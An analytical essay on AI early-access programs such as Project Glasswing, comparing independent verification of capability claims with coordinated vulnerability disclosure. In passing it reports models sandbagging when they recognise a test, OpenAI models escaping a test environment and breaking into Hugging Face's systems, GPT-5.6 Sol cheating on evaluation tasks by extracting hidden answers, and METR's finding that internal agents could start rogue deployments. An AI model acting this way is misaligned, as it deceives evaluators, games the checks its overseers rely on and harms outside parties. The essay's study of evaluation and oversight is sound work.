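# Early-access programs and the independent verification of AI capability claims

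## Early-access programs and what it takes to check a capability claim

In an early-access program, an AI company gives chosen outsiders a model, or information about it, before or instead of giving it to the public. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran such programs for models that are good at finding security flaws in software. Engineers can use these models to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use them to break in, so the companies wanted to give the engineers a head start.

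On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it did not plan to release the model generally, and it gave technical details only for some flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. Both decisions are easy to defend, but together they left most people with no way to test the claim, because the model and much of the evidence were too dangerous to release.

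Anthropic's statement is a capability claim, which is a developer's statement about what its model can do, how well it can do it, or what it has already done. Verification is independent when the people checking the claim choose their own method, may publish what they find, and have no stake in the answer. People in software security have dealt for decades with the related problem of how to handle true information that is dangerous to publish, and AI early-access programs borrow much of their practice.

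### How one flaw travels from finder to public

Coordinated disclosure means telling the makers of flawed software first and the public later, usually by an agreed date. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. It divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. This is fairly simple with one finder and one company, but gets harder when the flaw is in a component used in several products.

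Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture crashes a free software library for opening image files, and that five companies ship products containing the library. She must first decide whom to tell. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), a draft from an international association of security response teams, calls the library's maintainers the upstream vendor and the five companies downstream vendors. If she tells only the maintainers, they can fix the library, but each product stays vulnerable until its company adopts the fix, and the maintainers may not know who all five companies are. If she tells everyone, more people know the secret. She can also ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to work out who else ships the library and distribute the report.

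Those who receive the report then keep it secret until a set date, under an agreement called an embargo. Each company uses the time to confirm the flaw and to write and test a patch, but they rarely finish together. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* considers a case in which only four of five vendors are ready to publish. Publishing exposes the fifth vendor's customers, while waiting leaves the other four vendors' customers without a finished patch. According to CERT/CC, there is no clear consensus on what to do, but practice seems to default to what the majority of vendors are ready for, adjusted case by case for how many users and how much risk the late vendor represents.

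On the agreed date, the vendors publish their patches and a notice describing the flaw. Technical details come out at the same time or some weeks later. Users still have to install the patch, and FIRST lists many reasons they delay, including a vendor's record of poor updates and the cost of testing.

### Good and bad orders of events

CERT/CC has a compact way to judge how well such a case went. CERT/CC's *What Does Success Mean in CVD?* (the letters stand for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) reduces the life of a flaw to six events:

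- V: the vendor becomes aware of the flaw
- F: a fix is ready
- D: users have the fix deployed
- P: the public becomes aware
- X: an exploit, meaning working attack code, becomes public
- A: somebody observes attacks

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but most of these are impossible. A vendor cannot fix what it does not know about, and users cannot install a fix that does not exist, so V comes before F and F before D. In the model, public news also reaches the vendor at once, and a published exploit makes the public aware at once. That leaves 70 possible histories. CERT/CC scores them against twelve preferences about which event should come before another, such as a fix being ready before the public is aware, or the vendor being aware before attacks. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists the scores of all 70, and these five show the range.

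| Order | Preferences met, of 12 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| V F D P X A | 12 | Users have the fix before the public hears of the flaw |
| V F P D X A | 11 | News comes once a patch exists, and users install it before any exploit appears |
| V P F D X A | 10 | News gets out before the patch, but attackers are slow |
| V P A X F D | 5 | News gets out, attacks follow, and the patch comes last |
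| A X P V F D | 0 | Attackers are first and the vendor learns of the flaw from the public |

Most software cannot achieve the perfect score. When users must install a patch themselves, they have to be told about it, so the public must hear before deployment is complete, and the highest practical score is eleven. An embargo is meant to delay P until F has happened, but it can fail quickly. The Decoder describes a Linux flaw for which a researcher had negotiated five days of silence. Third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw published within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch ready.

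All 70 histories include publication (P). Publication comes late in a good history, but under this scheme a vendor can't improve its score by keeping a flaw secret forever.

The model leaves out time, as CERT/CC acknowledges, so a vendor that patches in a week can have the same score as one that takes two years. Disclosure deadlines, usually 90 days, address this. The best-known user of the 90-day limit is Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Before adopting it, the team's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes during that time took over six months, and some reports never led to a fix. These delays mattered because Project Zero had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same flaws.

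Project Zero now sends the vendor a full technical description of a flaw and warns that it will publish the description after 90 days, whether or not the flaw is fixed. If the vendor releases a patch in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch. A vendor that is nearly ready can get 14 more days. The deadline usually works. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under this rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch available.

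AI is now shortening the disclosure period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. The company argued that the old limit assumed that flaws were fixed at human speed and that others were unlikely to find them, and that neither assumption still holds. It also admitted that it had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

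### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program that began with its announcement on 7 April 2026. Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. These roughly 50 initial partners were to scan their own code and open-source code for flaws and fix what they found.

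Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so that partners could initially run the model for free, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the fixes it could disclose. Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements, which an Anthropic spokeswoman said they had requested themselves, according to Tech Brew. The company loosened the agreements in May. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been privately pressing for such a change.

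On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that partners had so far found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of the Mythos model with safeguards that withhold the ability that had made Mythos famous. If a student asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in software, it refuses and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, as an Anthropic manager explained in the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The US government also used its export-control powers to order a halt to the use of both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. By October, successors to both were available.

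On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three tiers for security teams that pass Anthropic's checks, all with fewer blocks than the public models. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members moved to the last. Two days later, when it introduced a longer-term security effort, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that although the partners had found many vulnerabilities, the reduction in risk was not yet sufficient.

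OpenAI started earlier and admitted more people. It opened a pilot on 5 February, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes. In April it released a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams after identity checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By August its program, Daybreak, had a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. Since November the program has offered the model that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces.

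Figures from the August launch show that testing the public product can reveal little about the restricted one. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the Red-tier model responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 2% for the Blue-tier version and 1.5% for the ordinary public model.

### Five kinds of outsider

"Outside experts have used the model" can mean very different things. A partner is an organization that gets a model for its own use, such as scanning its own code. A contracted evaluator does a defined job for the developer; Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes outside security firms that sort Claude's findings and notify the maintainers. A government institute tests models on the state's behalf. OpenAI, for instance, gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK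 AI Security Institute (AISI) to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. An embedded evaluator has staff inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. Researchers without access have only what the developer and these other groups publish.

To fully verify a capability claim, evaluators need access to the model or the evidence. They also need to choose their own method, because a developer that chooses the test can choose one its model passes. They need the right to publish unwelcome results, and they should have no financial or other stake in the outcome.

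| Outsider | Access | Own method | Right to publish | No stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Yes | On its own code | Limited by agreement | No |
| Contracted evaluator | To what the job needs | Partly; the developer sets the task | As the contract allows | No, the developer pays |
| Government institute | By arrangement with the developer | Yes | Usually, apart from sensitive details | Mostly; it needs access again next time |
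| Embedded evaluator | Deepest | Within an agreed scope | Often subject to the developer's redactions | Partly; the developer controls the access |
| Researcher without access | No | Only on public material | Yes | Usually |

The entries describe the usual case, and individual contracts differ. No group in the table fully meets all four requirements. Partners know best how useful the model is in daily work, but they received it free at first, and three of the launch partners (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also run the cloud services through which participants can buy it. The researchers with the fewest restrictions have no access to the model. Government institutes come closest to meeting all four requirements, but there are few of them, and they depend on developers for access, at least where no law requires developers to grant it.

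### Existence, scale and exclusivity

How much a missing requirement matters depends on what the developer has claimed. Announcements like the one of 7 April mix three kinds of claim, and a reader who accepts one can easily accept the other two as well.

A claim of existence is a claim that a result is real. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that an attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers have patched the flaw, so anyone with the skill can check the claim in the old code without access to the model.

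For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description, which is a short string computed from the text. Even a tiny change to the text gives a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the text. When Anthropic later releases the description of a flaw, readers can compute the hash again and confirm that the company had written that same description by April. Until then, the hash gives no evidence that the flaw is real.

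A claim of scale, such as "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", holds that there are many such results or that they are severe. Three examples cannot establish such a claim. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) stated that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and that, to its knowledge, the projects had patched 629, or about one in eight. Outsiders can examine the patched vulnerabilities once details are published, but they should hesitate to generalize from them, because maintainers do not choose at random what to fix first and may start with the worst flaws or the easiest to fix. A sound estimate needs the whole list, or a random sample drawn by someone other than the developer, and both require access to flaws that are still under embargo.

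A claim of exclusivity is a claim that no other available model could have produced the result. Anthropic implied one in June when it wrote that it expected many other companies to have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months, which suggests those companies did not have them yet. The case for restricting a model depends heavily on exclusivity, because keeping the model from the public protects little if models already on sale can find the same flaws.

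To test exclusivity, someone has to run the other models on the same code, with the same budget and hints, and count the flaws and false alarms each one reports. Researchers without access to Mythos Preview can do part of this by giving public models code with a flaw that has since become known. But they can only guess how much help Mythos Preview had, and newer models may have seen the published flaw in their training data, which makes the test less reliable. Several groups tried such comparisons in 2026, and their results need close examination too.

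### Where the comparison with security embargoes is weak

Coordinated disclosure suits the individual flaws a model finds as well as it suits any other vulnerabilities, but it suits the model's capability much less well.

Publishing the details of a software flaw does comparatively little harm once the flaw is fixed. The vendor ships a patch (F in CERT/CC's terms), users install it (D), and Project Zero then publishes its full account (P), partly so that defenders can test whether the fix is correct. A model's skill at finding flaws has no equivalent fix, so an account of how to draw out that skill stays useful to attackers as long as they can access a comparable model and any software remains unrepaired. Safeguards such as those on Fable 5 are the nearest thing to a fix, but they make release safer by blocking the behavior that a checker would need to observe.

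Early-access programs also differ from security embargoes in that an AI developer makes claims about its own product, while the finder of a security flaw makes a claim about somebody else's. In an embargo, the vendor gets the full technical report and has a strong reason to object if it is wrong, so at least one competent and skeptical reader sees the evidence before the public hears anything. When a vendor dismisses a report or declines to fix the flaw, Project Zero makes the report public. An AI developer presents its claims to partners who have asked for access to the product. A partner will notice if the flaws reported in its own code are false alarms, but it has much less reason to ask whether a cheaper model would have found the same flaws.

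Project Zero's deadline binds the vendor because the vendor does not control it. Anthropic set the 90-day date for its Glasswing report itself. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic's policy, sets deadlines for flaws in other people's software, but none for releasing the model or the evidence that it can do things other models cannot. If rivals catch up, as Anthropic expects, secrecy about Mythos Preview will no longer serve a purpose and the company could open the model to everyone. A fair test of the exclusivity claim would then require the old model and its competitors as they stood in April 2026, and neither Anthropic's disclosure policy nor Project Zero's requires anyone to keep them available.

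## The case that restricted access makes checking possible

Anthropic defends restricted access as a way to let outsiders check its work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wrote that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. So Anthropic gives selected evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

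Companies and researchers who favor this approach have each made parts of a longer argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Some evidence for a capability claim would help attackers or competitors, so developers won't publish it. The real alternative to checking by a chosen few is no checking.
2. A few outsiders with deep access learn more than many outsiders with the public product.
3. Secrecy is temporary, so everyone else can audit the claim later.
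4. In the meantime, partners use the model on their own systems and have their own reasons to report a tool that wastes their time.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. In Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argued that it would be irresponsible to disclose details of those flaws, and conceded that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

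### Scott Culp and "information anarchy"

People in software security had this dispute 25 years earlier. In the year before October 2001, five computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, caused billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, put part of the blame on people who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Each worm used a flaw for which such instructions had been widely published, and the people who wrote some of the worms had copied the published code and even the file names.

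Culp rejected defenders' claims that full publication helped administrators protect their systems, pushed them to act and put pressure on vendors. An administrator, he argued, can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said publication hadn't pushed users to act either, since few had installed the patches, even though vendors had issued some of them as much as a year before the worms struck. And if open discussion of flaws always led to attacks, he argued, vendors would find other ways to protect their customers. Culp favored what is now called coordinated disclosure, but wanted researchers to publish only which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do and how to prevent it.

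Large companies and security vendors welcomed Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Culp had compared publishing exploits to yelling "fire" in a crowded movie house. Elias Levy (2001) replied on the website SecurityFocus that the movie house really was on fire, and accused Culp of preferring an "information oligarchy".

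Culp worried that published instructions let relative novices build destructive worms, a concern that applies well to AI. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Culp also warned that vendors might retreat from openness. Similarly, AI developers who voluntarily give evaluators access can stop if the results hurt them.

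The aspirin comparison doesn't fit AI capability claims well. A patch works whether or not the person installing it believes the report behind it, so an administrator loses little by not seeing the evidence. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model has to know whether the model can do what its developer claims. Culp also doesn't support the idea that secrecy is temporary. He would have withheld attack instructions even after the patch, and his own example of worms that struck up to a year later suggests the danger can last long after a fix exists.

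### What deep access adds

Public models often refuse security work, so evaluators ask for a version without safeguards, often called a helpful-only model, which answers even harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety have compared versions with and without safeguards.

Several other organizations were allowed to read reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A trace can show that the model misunderstood the task, or that it did badly on purpose because it recognized a test. Both can look like a lack of skill to someone who sees only the answer.

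Evaluators can also examine more than a model's text output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to do this in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, so an evaluator can see when it nearly gave the right answer, where an ordinary test would record only a failure. Access to activations, the numbers a model computes internally, lets evaluators attack the model more effectively than with prompts alone. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, lets them find out whether a skill that is absent in normal use is easy to bring out.

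Internal data matters because a success means little without the number of attempts. The run in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. But Carlini and colleagues explained that it was one of a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic told them. An evaluator with the logs could count the runs, read the prompts and look for projects where the model found nothing.

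Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, favor embedded evaluators, who would work on site as inspectors already do in banking and nuclear power. These evaluators could interview staff, read incident reports and follow up quickly on anything surprising. This helps most with claims about a company's own practices. For example, testing a model can't show whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system, but the staff who receive the alerts can explain what happens to them.

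Evaluators also need time. AISI and the AI safety lab Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests and rerun the ones that go wrong. According to the January paper by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with better access miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to overstate a model's abilities because of a badly run test.

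Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model through further training. Few organizations outside the major labs can run that experiment. OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers, changed the experiment in response, and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. Such reviewers can catch a bad method, but they still depend on the developer to run the experiment and report the data honestly.

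Government testers have knowledge that a developer may lack. In describing its work with the US and UK institutes, Anthropic singled out their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling.

Even "deep" access can have large gaps. In July and August 2026, staff from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

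### What would have to be true

A few well-placed evaluators can clearly learn things that the public can't. For the argument to succeed, developers must also give evaluators access when it is inconvenient, and the secrecy must end while a check is still useful. The other conditions are empirical: claims that the public first took on trust must usually hold up, checkers must stay candid when the developer dislikes their findings, and the secrets that justified the restriction must stay secret.

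Developers don't always let evaluators test their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. A company that restricts access to its model can still choose no checking over selective checking.

Public release removes that choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 15 reports on its evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It produced 12 in partnership with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers were not involved. So it is fair to describe the alternative to restricted access as "no checking" only when release would be too dangerous, though this doesn't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview. Commercial sensitivity, Anthropic's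 other reason for secrecy, is a weaker justification for asking the public to accept less evidence, since the company is the main beneficiary.

Commercial secrets also undermine the promise of a later audit. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each published hash with the full document within 135 days of reporting the software flaw, but a training method has no patch date on which to base such a deadline. In one contract excerpt that OpenAI published, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they are trade secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

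### What partners notice

Even with free credits, partners lost time to false alarms, because their own engineers had to read each report and decide whether the flaw was real. Some flaws are quick to check. When a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a standard tool can detect the error, so a false report is easy to expose. Carlini and colleagues say they sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all of them turned out to be real.

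A partner's silence is harder to interpret. A partner disappointed by the model can stop using it, and has little to gain from telling a supplier whose next model it may want. Continued payment would be better evidence than testimonials. After the free credits, Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. A partner that keeps paying those prices probably finds the model useful, though this doesn't test exclusivity.

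### Whether the claims hold up

Early checks of Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's claims. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, in a field that was already improving rapidly.

The evidence for the scale of the findings was weaker. Anthropic's contracted security experts manually reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if the same rate of agreement held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. That is a big assumption because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not resemble the rest. The reviewers were also working for the company whose claim they supported.

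### Whether checkers stay candid

METR's reports are the best evidence that evaluators with privileged access can still publish unwelcome conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning traces, and gave up any right to approve the final report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low but thought its models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

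METR also acknowledged the limits of the four-company exercise. Any participant could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and the public might never have known that it took part. Because METR needed good relations with the companies, it was slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises counts in its favor. OpenAI's terms in 2025 were stricter. Outside assessors had to submit their publications for approval, and anything they produced with an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

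Readers can judge a checker's candor only if they see enough of the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators like METR not to lie outright. But she argues that they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, she says, nobody can tell good evaluators from bad ones, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. This is a serious problem for the case for restricted access, because the developer may need to withhold the same evidence that would show whether the checkers did their job well.

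### Whether secrets keep

Evaluators can handle secrets carefully. METR (2026) described a system with six levels of confidentiality, in which only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model and they refer to it by codename. But in August 2026, METR disclosed that in March somebody had stolen a key to its accounts for public models, and that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses.

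The most useful kinds of access are also among the most dangerous if misused or leaked. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, or work out parts of a model's design from its log-probabilities. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Working on site reduces some of these risks because the developer can control what leaves the building, but it also makes evaluators more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their task.

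All of this favors admitting very few people, but having so few makes it harder to tell whether they are candid and competent. A second evaluator could check the first one's judgment against the same evidence, but would also give attackers more staff and computers to target.

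## The case that restricted access compromises the checkers

Critics of early-access programs doubt that the results count as verification, however competent the checkers are, because the company that makes a claim also chooses who may check it and what they see. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, that the leading AI companies largely decide what to assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what to publish and how to interpret the results.

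People often make this as a single complaint about conflicts of interest, but it contains five mechanisms:

- The developer selects who checks.
- Contracts limit what the checkers may say.
- The checkers need the developer's goodwill to get access next time.
- Partners gain commercially if people believe the announcement.
- The developer withholds details, so critics have nothing to refute.

Any of these can operate without the others, and each would leave different evidence.

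Not all the critics want public release. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie described Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview as the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but objected that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" of the model's successes.

### Publication as the check

Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, answered Scott Culp's essay on "information anarchy" and favored full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw. Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, described how software companies came to fix flaws. At first, researchers reported flaws privately, and the companies ignored them or even threatened legal action. Later, researchers announced that a flaw existed but gave no details, and the companies called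 it "theoretical" and denied that it was real. The companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything.

According to this argument, publishing a flaw gets it patched faster. An unfixed flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, which publication makes worse. Publication also makes the flaw harder to deny, because any competent programmer can run the attack and watch it work.

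A credible threat to publish a flaw may be enough to make vendors fix it quickly. Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a blog post replying to Schneier, argued that vendors respond to the threat of publication. Schneier accepted in a 2007 essay that the threat is almost as good as publication, as long as researchers are prepared to carry it out. Project Zero's deadline works this way, and the team has rarely had to publish an unpatched flaw. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* argues that full disclosure helps attackers and that its supporters should admit this, but still defends the practice because many vendors would otherwise hide flaws and avoid paying for patches.

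A threat to publish does less to establish the truth, because the public sees no evidence unless someone carries out the threat. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the patch partly makes up for this, since a vendor that fixes a flaw has admitted, against its own interest, that the flaw was real. A developer that claims its AI model outperforms rivals makes no such admission. Outsiders also can't threaten to publish the evidence, because only the developer has it.

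### Who gets in

A developer could pick friendly checkers, but even a choice made for good reasons can distort the results. Schneier and Lie point out that language models do best on software like the software in their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Glasswing's first members included the largest makers of that software, so their experience is weak evidence of how the model performs on medical devices, industrial control systems or a regional bank's software. Schneier and Lie expect the model to be weaker on those systems on its own, but worry that an attacker who knows the field could make up for the weakness.

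A wider group of testers would also try more things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than developers employ or hire to do so, and that their backgrounds are more varied.

In June, Anthropic said it planned to admit more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers. So far it hasn't excluded every skeptic. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, was offered access through Glasswing and still called the rollout a marketing stunt, according to ProPakistani's *New Test Shows Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the "Greatest Marketing Stunt Ever"*.

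Anthropic chooses which organizations get access, however many it admits. A study could test whether this affects the results by selecting some checkers at random from the applicants and comparing their findings with those of the checkers Anthropic picked. If Anthropic's picks reported that the model performed markedly better on similar software, selection would be the likely reason. Even a list of the applicants Anthropic turned down would help show whether its choices skew the findings.

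### What the contracts allow

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR said that both sides informally understood the review to cover confidential information, and that it had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that nobody should therefore treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

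A right of approval matters most when the results can be presented in more than one way, as they could here. METR was estimating the length of software task, measured by the time a person would need, at which GPT-5.6 Sol would fail half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. In such a case, a developer could push for a more flattering presentation without asking anyone to write something false. Nothing METR reported suggests that OpenAI did so.

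METR itself defends some review by developers, because they share more when they know their secrets won't leak. An evaluator can reassure readers by describing what was cut. After METR's earlier report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them had affected the conclusions. Readers still have to trust him on that, but they can at least see that his claim is plausible given the kinds of material removed. The clearest sign of a harmful contract would be a draft whose conclusions became milder after the developer reviewed it.

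*Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had asked for confidentiality because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. When Anthropic loosened the agreements in May, it let partners share findings even with the media. This made it possible to test whether the agreements had kept partners quiet. If partners then published disappointing results they had known about for weeks, the agreements had probably silenced them. If they published nothing, either they had no bad news or something other than the contract was holding them back.

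### The next invitation

Evaluators who are completely free to publish can still hold back findings. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they may avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw access, because developers take part voluntarily and evaluators need good relations with them to see future models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on the industry's resources feel this pressure even without censorship. Charnock and colleagues, who favor embedded evaluators, add that evaluators may soften their findings after becoming close to the developer's staff.

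An evaluator's dependence on developers can extend beyond a single evaluation. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to start an evaluation practice. A firm that sells evaluations to developers has a reason to keep them as customers.

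Adan and colleagues looked for the effects of dependence in twelve African AI evaluation projects. Groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or model access achieved at most partial independence. The result is partly true by definition, because the study's measure of independence includes whether an evaluator can keep working without a provider's approval. The result doesn't show that the dependent groups reached more lenient conclusions.

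Softened findings are hard to detect because they look just like findings that were mild to begin with. The best test would give the same model and evidence to two evaluators, only one of whom needed the developer's goodwill, and compare their reports. It would also be evidence of pressure if developers regularly stopped inviting evaluators after harsh reports. Defenders can point to METR's unwelcome findings about companies it works with as evidence that dependence doesn't silence every evaluator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects proposals for reducing the pressure, including pooling funding for audits and having a regulator rotate the auditors.

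### Partners with something to gain

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that within a month of Glasswing's launch, Anthropic had expanded its partnership with Amazon, a launch partner, in a deal that included a $5 billion investment and up to $20 billion more later. As an investor, Amazon benefits when people believe Anthropic's model is far ahead. CrowdStrike, another partner, sells protection against the kinds of attack the announcement warned about.

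Some partners also have a reason to understate what the model can do. Apple and Microsoft look bad when an outside model finds serious flaws in their products, so a software maker that confirms a flaw in its own code is more credible than an investor who praises the model. If commercial gain is shaping what partners say, investors and resellers should praise the model more than partners who only use it, and their praise should exceed what the number of flaws they patch would justify.

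### Nothing to refute

At a security conference in 2006, two researchers showed a video in which they took over an Apple laptop through a wireless card that they refused to identify. *Faux Disclosure* (Schneier, 2006) recommended an essay criticizing them for disclosing a flaw without really disclosing it. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that nobody could independently verify such an announcement, and wondered whether its real purpose was to make the researchers look cool.

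The security researcher Davi Ottenheimer made a similar complaint about Mythos Preview in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on his website, flyingpenguin. He wrote that Anthropic's 244-page system card, which describes the model and its tests, contains no count or list of the previously unknown flaws and no false-alarm rate. The claim of "thousands" of flaws appears only in the launch announcements.

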